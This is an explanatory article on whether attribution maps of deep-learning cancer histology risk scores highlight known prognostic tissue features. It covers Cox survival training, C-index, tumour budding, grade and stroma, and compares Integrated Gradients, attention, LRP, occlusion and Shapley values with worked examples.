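# Do attribution maps of cancer-histology risk scores point to known prognostic features?

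## What is a histology risk score, and which tissue features already predict outcome?

A histology risk score is a number that a computer model calculates from an image of a patient's tumour tissue. A higher score means a worse predicted outcome, usually an earlier death or an earlier return of the cancer after surgery. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, have long predicted outcome by eye, using features such as the loss of normal gland structure or tumour cells inside a vessel. Over the past decade, researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict outcome from the same slides without specifying which features to use. These networks give no explanation for their scores, so researchers use attribution maps to try to explain them. An attribution map colours the slide by how much each region contributed to the score, according to a chosen method. Pathologists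 can then check whether the coloured regions contain anything they already link to a poor outcome.

### From a piece of tissue to one number

After an operation, the laboratory fixes the tumour in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax and cuts sections a few micrometres thick. A technician stains each section with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink. Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019) note in *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning* that these H&E slides exist for virtually every patient with colorectal cancer. Histology risk scores therefore need no extra tissue or new laboratory test, which explains much of the interest in them.

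A scanner then turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, a digital image of the entire section. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast, a commercial breast cancer risk score, lists a resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel for one of the two permitted scanners. At that resolution, a section of 20 by 15 millimetres contains 4.8 billion pixels. Repeat scans can also change a tumour's risk category. When three US laboratories scanned the same 50 tumours on five separate days with this scanner model, 47 kept the same category in all 15 scans. One tumour close to the cut-off was classed as low risk in 53% of scans and high risk in the rest.

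Standard networks cannot take in billions of pixels at once, so software cuts the image into small square tiles and discards those that show only glass. Kather and colleagues used tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, each covering a square of tissue 112 micrometres wide, enough for several dozen cells. A section of the size above would yield about 24,000 such tiles. Kather and colleagues also standardised the colours, because slight differences in the red and blue hues between slides had biased their network's classifications.

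In *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of a model with a typical design. Its encoder, RetCCL, is a network pretrained on histology images that turns each tile into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Each slide therefore has thousands of embeddings but only one label, the patient's outcome, and no labels showing which tiles matter. Training under these conditions is called multiple-instance learning, and the standard method is attention pooling.

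Attention pooling works as follows. A small network computes a raw number for each tile from its embedding. A softmax function (raise e to each raw number, then divide by the total) converts these into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1. The model then averages the embeddings with those weights. If h₁ to hₙ are the embeddings and a₁ to aₙ the weights, the slide's own embedding is

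z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

and a final layer converts z into the risk score.

An attention weight is therefore a tile's share in the average, and it does not show whether the tile raises or lowers the risk. Suppose the final layer is a plain weighted sum, so that each tile has a value that is positive if its type of tissue raises the score. A tile with weight 0.010 and value −2 changes the score by −0.02, while a tile with weight 0.002 and value +15 changes it by +0.03. A map of attention weights would show the first tile as five times as bright as the second, although the second has the larger effect and is the only one that raises the risk. When the final layers are more complicated, the score cannot be divided simply into tile values, and researchers use attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real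 one.

Most clinical uses need risk groups rather than a continuous score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The group that developed the model Reitsam and colleagues studied used the median score of the training cohort, −0.135. Whether a patient counts as high-risk therefore depends on the population used to set the cut-off as well as on the patient's score. Kather and colleagues also used a median, taken from a large public collection of mostly American cases (TCGA), so by construction about half of those patients fell into the high-risk group. With the same cut-off, 34% of patients in a German cohort did.

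### Training and testing on survival times

Each patient's label has two parts, a length of time and whether the patient died at the end of it. Many patients are censored, meaning that they were still alive when the study closed or had stopped coming to appointments. Dropping them would waste data and bias the result, since long survivors are the most likely to be censored. Counting their last visit as a death would be worse. Their records still show that they lived at least until that visit.

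Four invented patients are enough to show how models use this.

| Patient | Months of follow-up | Status at the end | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | died | 1.0 |
| B | 20 | alive, lost to follow-up | 0.2 |
| C | 30 | died | 0.0 |
| D | 60 | alive | 0.5 |

The usual training target is the Cox loss, named after the statistician David Cox. At each death, it compares the score of the patient who died with the scores of everyone still under observation at that moment. The loss is small when the patient who died had one of the higher scores. In symbols, with s for a patient's score,

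loss = − Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

where i runs over the patients who died and j over everybody still under observation when patient i died, including i.

When A dies at 10 months, all four patients are in the comparison, and A's share of the total is 2.72 / 6.59, or 0.41. When C dies at 30 months, only C and D remain, and C's share is 1 / 2.65, or 0.38. The loss is the sum of the two negative logarithms, 1.86. Raising C's score from 0 to 1 would lower the loss to 1.59, so training pushes C's score up. Patient B is censored, so B adds no term to the loss but still counts in the first comparison. The method assumes that patients drop out for reasons unrelated to their risk. If the sickest patients tend to drop out, the scores will be biased.

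This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to everyone's score doesn't change the loss. A score of −0.135 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

The hazard is the rate at which patients die at a given moment among those still alive, and a hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. *Prognostic value of the combined analysis of pathologists and artificial intelligence (CAPAI)*, a Dutch study presented by Bakker, Franken and colleagues in 2025, sorted 453 patients with colon cancer into risk groups with CAPAI, a tool that combines an image-based score with tumour stage. The hazard ratio for high against low risk was 7.9 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 15.2). After three years, 93.7% of the low-risk group had not died of their cancer, against 60.4% of the high-risk group. These percentages are consistent with the hazard ratio. If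 hazards stay in proportion, survival in the high-risk group should equal survival in the low-risk group raised to the power of the hazard ratio, and 0.937 to the power 7.9 is about 0.60. The hazard ratio is not the ratio of deaths, which here is 39.6% to 6.3%, or a little over six.

Researchers usually measure a score's overall quality with the C-index, the share of usable patient pairs that the score ranks in the right order. A pair is usable only if the data show who died first. In the table, A died before the last contact with B, C and D, which gives three usable pairs. C died while D was alive, which gives a fourth. B and C cannot be compared because nobody knows whether B was still alive at 30 months, and B and D cannot be compared either. The score ranks A's three pairs correctly and the pair of C and D incorrectly, so its C-index is 0.75. Random ranking would give about 0.5.

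A C-index depends on the patients tested as well as on the model. In colorectal cancer, five-year survival is over 90% at stage I and 11 to 15% at stage IV, according to Baumann, Carreño-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer*. A score could therefore do well on patients of all stages by detecting only signs of stage. It might do much worse among stage II patients alone, for whom doctors most need help deciding on chemotherapy.

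### What pathologists already look for

For judging attribution maps, a known prognostic feature is one whose link to outcome researchers established without the model under study. Colorectal cancer has the longest list of such features, and much of the work on maps concerns it. According to Baumann and colleagues, the most important prognostic factor in this cancer is still stage, which records how deep the tumour has grown and whether it has reached lymph nodes or other organs. The features that a pathologist reads from the slide rank below stage. The international reporting guideline for colorectal cancer has 25 elements, some "core" (essential for treatment and staging) and others "non-core" (recommended on weaker evidence). Grade and invasion are core elements, while tumour budding is non-core.

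Tumour budding is the presence of single tumour cells, or clusters of up to four, that appear detached from the main mass at the tumour's invading edge. The pathologist counts the buds in the field along that edge where they are most numerous. Reitsam and colleagues use the standard categories of Bd1 (0 to 4 buds), Bd2 (5 to 9) and Bd3 (10 or more). More buds mean a worse outlook. The evidence for this is strongest in colorectal cancer, but researchers have reported the same association in several other carcinomas.

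Grade describes how far the tumour has lost the structure of the tissue it came from. In the bowel, a low-grade tumour still forms recognisable glands, while a high-grade tumour grows in sheets or scattered cells. The guideline grades a tumour by its least differentiated part, so a small disordered area can make the whole tumour high-grade. Higher grade predicts worse outcome in most cancers, but the criteria differ between organs. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by gland pattern (the Gleason score), and breast cancer by gland formation, the look of the nuclei and the number of dividing cells. There is therefore no reason to expect a model trained on one organ to respond to another organ's version of grade.

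Necrosis is dead tumour tissue, which appears on an H&E slide as pink debris with broken nuclei. More necrosis generally goes with worse survival in cancers including colorectal and kidney cancer. Even a small necrotic area can count as high necrosis, and the example Reitsam and colleagues show is a tumour with 7.5% of its area necrotic.

Vascular invasion means tumour cells are inside a vein or lymphatic vessel, the routes by which cancer spreads, and it is associated with worse outcomes in many cancers. Perineural invasion is tumour growth along a nerve. Baumann and colleagues define it as tumour that surrounds at least a third of the nerve's circumference and enters any of its layers. In colorectal cancer, perineural invasion is associated with poor prognosis, particularly in stage II. Both features are small and local. A single invaded vessel may take up one or two tiles out of 24,000,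 so an attribution map could look much the same overall whether or not it marked the vessel.

Stroma is the supporting tissue around the tumour cells, mostly fibres and the cells that make them. The tumour-stroma ratio measures how much of the tumour area is stroma. Patients with stroma-rich colon cancers have worse outcomes and benefit less from chemotherapy after surgery, according to the abstract of *Automating tumor-stroma ratio quantification in colon cancer patients from the UNITED study*. In *Added value of tumor-stroma ratio to postsurgery circulating tumor DNA* (2026), adding the ratio to stage and a blood test for tumour DNA improved the sorting of stage III patients by risk.

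Despite its name, the "deep stroma score" that Kather and colleagues built in 2019 measures something much broader than the tumour-stroma ratio. It adds up five tissue classes, including fat, muscle, debris and lymphocytes. The score predicted shorter survival (hazard ratio 1.99, after adjustment for stage, sex and age).

Tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes are immune cells in and around the tumour. Unlike the other features here, they usually predict a better outcome, including in colorectal cancer, melanoma and triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors most breast cancer drugs act on. In clear cell kidney cancer, the best-known exception, dense infiltration has often gone with shorter survival.

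The 2019 study by Kather and colleagues estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of nine tissue classes and, oddly, got 1.226 for lymphocytes, which would link them to worse outcomes. That figure deserves little weight, because plain background, which is empty glass, got a hazard ratio of 0.015, as if it protected patients almost completely. Each ratio compares a region made up entirely of one class with a region containing none of it. Real regions differ far less than that, so small errors are greatly magnified. The lymphocyte class also doesn't distinguish lymphoid follicles in normal bowel wall from lymphocytes among tumour cells. Finding lymphocytes in a highlighted tile therefore doesn't show whether the tile raised or lowered the risk score.

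How well pathologists agree on these features limits how well any map can match them. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. If two pathologists each call 30% of tumours high grade, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or only 0.52.

Pathologists can agree very closely when the task is clear. In one study covered by Baumann and colleagues, they reached a kappa of 0.94 on whether a lymph node contained cancer. For grade, the same review describes variability between observers as high, and it recommends a consensus of several pathologists over the reading of one. Budding and lymphocytes also leave room for judgement. Two pathologists can pick different fields for the bud count or disagree about whether a cell cluster is detached, and a difference of one bud can change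 the category from Bd1 to Bd2. For lymphocytes, they must estimate a percentage by eye over tissue that varies from place to place. A map that matches one pathologist's reading imperfectly may therefore match it about as well as a second pathologist's reading would.

### How close the scores are to patients

Some of these models are already products. Histotype Px Colorectal, from the Norwegian company DoMore Diagnostics, analyses H&E slides from stage II and III colorectal cancer to help decide who needs chemotherapy. It has a European CE mark. According to Proscia, a pathology software company that partnered with DoMore in 2024, the mark was granted under the older EU directive for diagnostic tests, and the test was then for research use only outside the EU. *Precision biomarker based on digital pathology and artificial intelligence*, a project report on CORDIS, the EU's research database,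 covers the year to May 2025 and states that the test still needs more clinical validation before it can enter guidelines and qualify for reimbursement. In November 2026, the ICT&health trade article *AI biomarker could improve colorectal cancer treatment* still described the test as one that "could" guide chemotherapy.

The Dutch CAPAI study is the most informative test of its approach so far because none of its patients had chemotherapy, so their outcomes reflect the disease and the surgery without a drug effect. It included 453 patients from 65 hospitals. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* reports that the image model alone labelled 251 patients as good prognosis, 55 as uncertain and 147 as poor. Adding stage and the lymph node count cut the worst group to 82, and CAPAI placed 215 patients in the low-risk group. The hazard ratio of 7.9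 is for the combined tool, not the image score.

Arsela Prelaj, the oncologist invited to discuss the results, praised the work but raised the possibility of selection bias. Doctors may have withheld chemotherapy from patients who already looked likely to do well, which would inflate the survival figures. The study was also retrospective, and Bakker said prospective validation must come before clinical use. Predicting outcome is also not enough to guide treatment. Good survival without chemotherapy in the low-risk group is encouraging, but finding out whether high-risk patients benefit more from the drugs requires a comparison with treated patients, which was still under way.

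Regulators have moved faster in the United States. The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025 and created a new device class for software that predicts cancer outcome from digital images (FDA, 2025). The developers trained the model on patient outcomes, with 1,133 cases of distant metastasis and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. The FDA reports that, in a validation study of 886 patients, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk group and 3.3% in the low-risk group. The breast version followed on 4 May 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). In Europe, RlapsRisk BC, another breast cancer score, obtained its CE mark under the newer and stricter EU regulation in April 2026, according to LabMedica's *AI Precision Tests Deliver Cancer Risk Insights from Routine H&E Slides* (2026).

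According to FDA documents, both Artera products start from slides that a pathologist has chosen for the highest grade or Gleason score, so a known prognostic feature shapes the input before the model runs. The FDA's requirements for the new class cover labelling, reproducibility and clinical evidence, but do not include showing which tissue drove a score. The breast report gives the doctor a score, a risk group and the observed five- and ten-year risks, but no map. These scores reached the market because of their record of predicting outcomes. If maps contribute anything, it is mostly to researchers' understanding and doctors' trust.

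### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose an attribution map of a colon cancer slide highlights a strip along the invading edge, and a pathologist finds many tumour buds there. We would still need separate evidence that the model has learned to detect budding and that budding is why the patient is at risk.

One claim is that the highlighted strip drove the model's score. Researchers call this faithfulness, and they can test it without a pathologist, for instance by removing the highlighted tiles and checking whether the score changes more than it does after removing random tiles.

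Another claim is that the highlighted tissue matches a known prognostic feature. Checking this requires pathologists, a definition such as the Bd categories for tumour budding, and comparison tiles from the same slides, since buds in highlighted tiles mean little if they are just as common elsewhere. A map that looks sensible to an expert is plausible, but that isn't evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on. A method that always highlights the tumour's edge would produce plausible maps for almost any model, even one that ignored budding. Conversely, a faithful map may highlight tissue that no guideline mentions. This could be an error, such as a response to staining differences between hospitals, or a new prognostic feature, as researchers have argued for clusters of tumour cells close to fat.

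The last claim is that the marked tissue explains why the patient does worse. Even a faithful map that matches a known feature is not enough to establish this. Tumour cells near fat, for example, could predict a worse outcome because contact with fat helps the cancer spread, or because tumours that have reached the fat have grown deeper and are at a later stage. The model's score and map would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the model, such as comparing patients at the same stage with and without the feature, or studying how the cells behave in the laboratory.

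## How does an attribution method decide which regions drove the score?

Attribution methods differ in how they define a region's contribution to the risk score. Some measure how the score responds to small changes in the region, and others measure how far it falls when the region is deleted. The most common approach reuses the attention weights that the model has already calculated. The same model and slide can therefore produce quite different maps. Integrated Gradients has one of the most explicit definitions of contribution and was designed to fix a flaw in a simpler method.

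### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each input contributes its coefficient times its value. A deep network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. A simple attribution method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each input's gradient by its value.

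*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a network with a single input whose output rises with the input until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so Gradient × Input assigns the input zero attribution. A risk model could behave in the same way. If its score levelled off once a slide had 20 necrotic tiles, a slide with 200 would have gradients near zero for necrosis, and the map would miss necrosis in the patients who had the most of it.

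Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by starting from a baseline, a reference input that is supposed to carry no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients on the way. For input number i,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the model, x the real input, x′ the baseline, and α the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, so an input's attribution is the distance it moved times the model's average sensitivity to it. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 times 2 is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

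The attributions always add up to the score minus the baseline score, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Each short step along the path changes the score by the gradient times the distance moved, summed over all inputs. Integrated Gradients adds up these products separately for each input, so the attributions together equal the whole change in the score.

### A worked example

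Suppose a risk score is x₁ × x₂, where x₁ measures clusters of tumour cells and x₂ measures their contact with fat. A slide with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 scores 6.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the path has reached (2α, 3α) at position α. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5 over the path. Since x₁ moved by 2, its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is the current value of x₁, which is 2α and averages 1. Since x₂ moved by 3, its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3.

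If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a tumour with some clusters and no contact with fat, the path runs through (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ still averages 1.5, but x₁ changes by only 1, so its attribution falls to 1.5. The gradient for x₂ is now 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 3 gives 4.5. A baseline with a score above zero also changes the total attribution.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution to clusters | Attribution to fat contact | Total |
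|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Every row uses the same model and slide. Fat contact looks as important as clusters in the first row and three times as important in the second. None of the rows is wrong, because each compares the slide with a different baseline. A map is therefore hard to interpret if its baseline isn't reported.

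Completeness also doesn't reveal how the inputs work together. A model with the score 1.5x₁ + x₂ would also give this slide 6, and its attributions from (0, 0) would also be 3 and 3. But removing the contact with fat would lower this model's score to 3 and the original model's to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address such interactions. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of heatmaps for slide models in general. It instead measures how closely a model's behaviour follows human-readable rules, such as a rule that two kinds of tissue must both be present.

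### Replacing the integral with a sum

Software can't usually solve the integral exactly, so it calculates the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the path and averages them:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m.

In the example with baseline (0, 0), 20 steps give attributions of 3.15 each, for a total of 6.3 instead of the true 6. With 64 steps, the total is 6.09. Both totals are too high because the sum uses the gradients at the far end of each step, where they are larger in this example.

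Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a strongly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the total with the score minus the baseline score, and to add steps if they differ. This comparison only tests the arithmetic, and every row of the table above would pass it.

### Why a straight line?

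Many paths connect a baseline to an input, and the attributions depend on which path is used. In the example, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 and then x₂ from 0 to 3 attributes all 6 to fat contact and none to clusters, because the score stays at zero until x₂ starts to rise. Raising x₂ first attributes all 6 to clusters instead, and both paths satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose between paths using axioms, properties that they argued any reasonable method should have. An input that doesn't affect the model's output should get zero attribution. Two networks that always give the same output should get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. Together with completeness, these requirements leave only methods that add up gradients along some path. Among single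 paths, only the straight line guarantees equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values.

The case for the straight line is weaker than this suggests. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, as Shapley values do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review of attribution methods, points out that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also do not specify the baseline, which changed the answer in the table.

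### What is a blank slide?

A baseline should represent the absence of information. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, and *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the same example for networks that separate benign from malignant breast images. Black is an odd choice for an H&E slide because empty glass is white and the darkest spots are nuclei, which are full of stained DNA. The formula multiplies each pixel's gradient by its distance from the baseline, so nearly black pixels get almost no attribution however strongly the model responds to them, even though dark nuclei are among the first things a pathologist looks for.

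*Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead set each colour channel of the baseline image to its average value in the training set. Dark nuclei differ greatly from this baseline and can receive credit, while tissue of average colour receives little. The study reported that its map fitted the expectation that dark, crowded nuclei are a strong sign of cancer, but part of that fit may come from the baseline.

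When the input is a set of embeddings, the simplest baseline is a vector of zeros. This works fairly well in language models because training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words towards zero, but a histology encoder may not do the same with unimportant tissue. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) warn that a zero vector may have an unintended meaning for the model. They also object to the dataset average, which is skewed towards the most common class, and to randomly chosen tiles, which may come from the same class as the slide under study. They instead sample tiles from the opposite class, so the baseline for a slide with tumour comes from slides without tumour.

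| Baseline | What the map compares the slide with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | A picture without light | Dark nuclei get little credit |
| Average pixel values | An even wash of stain colour | Tissue of average colour gets little credit |
| Zero embeddings | A list of zeros | May not correspond to any tissue |
| Cohort average | A patient made of averages | Favours whatever tissue is most common |
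| Non-tumour tiles | Healthy tissue | Can highlight features that every tumour shares |

The last drawback is serious for risk scores. All the patients in a survival study have cancer, so doctors want to know what distinguishes a dangerous tumour from a less dangerous one. A map that uses healthy tissue as its baseline may mostly mark the tumour itself. A baseline of tiles from low-scoring patients would suit that question better, but the map would then depend on which patients the researchers picked.

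Risk scores trained with the Cox loss also have no natural zero, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest checking that the baseline's score is close to zero, which makes sense for the probability that a photograph contains a dog but not for these risk scores.

Other survival models have a built-in reference point, which may be strange. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) used models that divide follow-up into intervals and predict the hazard in each, which is the probability that a patient who has survived so far dies in that interval. The risk score is minus the sum of the probabilities of surviving to the end of each interval. In the paper's heatmaps, red means higher risk, and blue lower risk, than that of a patient with a 50% hazard in every interval. With four intervals, that patient would score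 −0.94. A patient with a 10% hazard in every interval would score −3.10 and count as low risk, even if most people with the same cancer did better.

For models that predict a continuous quantity, the same group lets the user set the reference. One of their models predicts a measure of faulty DNA repair that has a clinical cut-off of 42. They retrained it to predict the difference from 42, so the map shows evidence for a value above or below the cut-off. Researchers could do the same with the cut-off between risk groups.

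### Why maps of slide models usually stop at tiles

Developers often leave the encoder unchanged and train only the smaller network that combines the embeddings into a score. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues point out that explaining this smaller network is enough to give each tile an attribution value, and that the encoder has to be explained only to map individual pixels.

Integrated Gradients treats every entry of every tile's embedding as an input, so the RetCCL encoder gives 2,048 inputs per tile. A tile's attribution is the sum of its entries' attributions, and it can be positive or negative. Completeness still holds, so the tile attributions add up to the slide's score minus the baseline score.

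Attributing the score to individual pixels would take far more computation. A slide with 24,000 tiles and a path of 64 steps would need about 1.5 million tile passes through the encoder, each followed by a gradient calculation. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies, report that the more exact methods often take hours per slide and suggest working with embeddings as a remedy.

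This saving reduces the map's detail, because a tile's attribution doesn't show which of its several dozen cells mattered. If a tile contains both tumour clusters and fat, the method gives the whole tile one value instead of splitting it between the two, as the worked example did. A person has to look at the tile and judge what in it could have raised the score.

### A current implementation

*When Slides Met Scans* (Krishnamoorthy and Pal, October 2026), a study of clear cell kidney cancer, gives a detailed example of these choices. The researchers trained a model on tissue slides and CT scans from 210 patients, 46 of whom died of the disease. They first grouped 100,000 tiles into 16 typical kinds of tissue, called prototypes. For each patient, the model receives the share of tissue belonging to each prototype and that tissue's average appearance and variability, rather than the roughly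 6,300 individual tiles per slide.

The baseline replaced the content of a patient's slides and scan with the cohort average and kept the positions of the CT regions. With 64 steps, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the correct total was 0.0026, which is tiny compared with individual contributions of up to 1.58.

For one high-risk patient, who died after 0.3 years, the baseline score was −0.47, the slide contributed 1.58 and the scan 0.81, which add up to the patient's score of 1.92. The scores were standardised so that their average was close to zero, but the average input scored −0.47 because a nonlinear model doesn't generally give the average input the average score. Even with a cohort-average baseline, the contributions therefore explain how a patient's score differs from the score of that average input, not from the average score.

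The contributions also depend on the model. In a model trained on CT scans alone, the same scan contributed 2.33 to the patient's score, almost three times as much as in the combined model.

Two features of the study limit what its maps can show. Integrated Gradients gave each prototype a value, and the software then spread that value over the tiles according to how well each tile fitted the prototype, so the coloured slides are not tile-by-tile attributions. Two tiles that fit the same prototype equally well get the same share of its value, even if one contains an invaded vessel. The attributions are also in-sample, because the model was fitted to all 210 patients, including those whose slides were mapped. Such a model may have picked up accidental features of its training patients, and a map would show these as readily as real signs of risk. The C-index and the risk percentiles came from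 patients not used to train the model, so the maps and the performance figures describe different fits of the model.

The maps were still useful for finding faults. One highlighted a blue ring that turned out to be pen ink. According to the paper, the model could still use ink and scanner differences as shortcuts.

### Contrastive Integrated Gradients

Vu and colleagues responded to the baseline problem with a new baseline and a new quantity to explain. Ordinary Integrated Gradients divides up the change in the model's output. Their method divides up the squared distance between the model's output at each point on the path and its output at the baseline:

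CIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂‖f(x′ + α(x − x′)) − f(x′)‖² / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here f gives the logits, the class scores before the model converts them into probabilities, and the double bars stand for distance. The gradient is therefore large where the output is moving away from the baseline's, for example from "no tumour" towards "tumour". Completeness now means that the attributions add up to the squared distance between the slide's logits and the baseline's.

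Each baseline in the experiments consisted of tiles from 30 slides of the opposite class, and the methods used 50 steps. The main test replaces baseline tiles with the slide's own tiles, starting with the highest attribution, and measures how soon the classifier gives the right answer. For slides with breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the contrastive method scored 0.950 with CLAM, a widely used attention model, against 0.891 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.356 for a random order. With a simpler network the two methods were practically equal, at 0.965 and 0.962. All the path methods used the same baseline, so any gain comes from the squared distance. The comparison does not test whether non-tumour tiles are a better baseline than zeros or averages.

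For risk scores the method has a more basic limitation, because a squared distance has no sign. Patients scoring 2 above and 2 below the baseline would both have attributions adding up to 4. The method also averages the absolute values across each tile's embedding, which removes any remaining minus signs. That is reasonable for finding a tumour, where the question is whether a tile matters. On a map of a risk score, however, lymphocytes that lowered the risk and tumour buds that raised it would have the same colour. The method has been tested only on classification, and a version for survival would need to restore the sign.

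### The same slide under other methods

The alternatives to Integrated Gradients are easier to compare on a slide with only two tiles. Suppose one tile shows muscle, with an attention weight of 0.8 and a risk value of 0, and the other shows tumour buds, with a weight of 0.2 and a risk value of 2. The score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and all of it comes from the tumour-bud tile, which has the lower attention weight.

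To calculate the gradient attributions, we also need to know how the weights depend on the tiles. Suppose each tile's embedding is its risk value, and its raw attention number is −0.69 times that value. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2.

| Method | Muscle tile | Tumour tile | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.8 | 0.2 | The tile's share in the average |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | −0.04 | Sensitivity at the real input, times the value |
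| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Share of the score's change from two tiles of value 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | Share of the score's change from two tiles of value 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | 0.4 | Part of the score traced back to the tile |
| One tile at a time | 0 | 2 | Score of a slide made of that tile alone |
| Occlusion | −1.6 | 0.4 | Score with the tile minus score without it |
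| Shapley value | −0.8 | 1.2 | Average change when the tile joins, over all orders |

All the methods except Gradient × Input agree that the tumour tile raises the score. In Gradient × Input, a higher risk value would also reduce the tile's attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. The methods disagree about the muscle, which adds nothing itself but has 80% of the weight in the average. Without it, the score would be 2. Whether this dilution counts as lowering the risk depends on the method's definition, which a reader can't tell from the map.

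**Attention** is popular because the weights are available as soon as the model has calculated a score. But Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call it conceptually unclear how the areas a model focuses on relate to the survival risk it predicts. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that tiles with low attention can still contribute substantially to the score because these models include nonlinear steps.

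**Grad-CAM** works inside a convolutional network, so in histology it usually explains a single tile. The network produces a stack of small grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image. The resulting map is coarse. In a common type of network, a 224-pixel-wide tile is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid, so each square covers about 16 micrometres, roughly the size of a tumour cell. Innani and colleagues note that Grad-CAM doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered the score, and that pooling tiles into a slide score can distort its gradients.

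**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, adapted LRP to slide models by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. In the two-tile slide, the tumour tile supplied the entire average of 0.4, so it receives the whole score.

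LRP's attributions depend on which of several sets of rules is used to divide up each layer. Sundararajan and colleagues also constructed two networks with identical outputs for which LRP gave different attributions, which breaks one of their axioms. But LRP takes only one backward pass, compared with dozens for Integrated Gradients.

**Occlusion** means removing or covering a region and measuring the change in the score. Covering part of an image with a black square makes it unlike any real microscope image, and the model may react to the square itself. Removing whole tiles is safer, since slide models accept any number of tiles. But removing them one at a time can understate a feature that many tiles share. If 500 tiles show the same necrosis, deleting one hardly changes the score, and the necrosis can look unimportant.

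**Shapley values** deal with redundancy by averaging each tile's effect on the score over every order in which the tiles could be added to the slide. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a shared gain fairly. They agree with Integrated Gradients on the fat-contact example for all three baselines, but not in general. For example, if the score is the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half.

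The main obstacle to using Shapley values on tiles is the amount of computation. Three tiles can be added in 6 orders and ten tiles in about 3.6 million. Hense and colleagues studied slides with about 10,450 tiles on average, and they judge that even a sampling method whose computation grows only with the square of the number of tiles is impractical at that size. Innani and colleagues recommend Shapley values for models with a short list of meaningful inputs, such as cell densities and gland counts.

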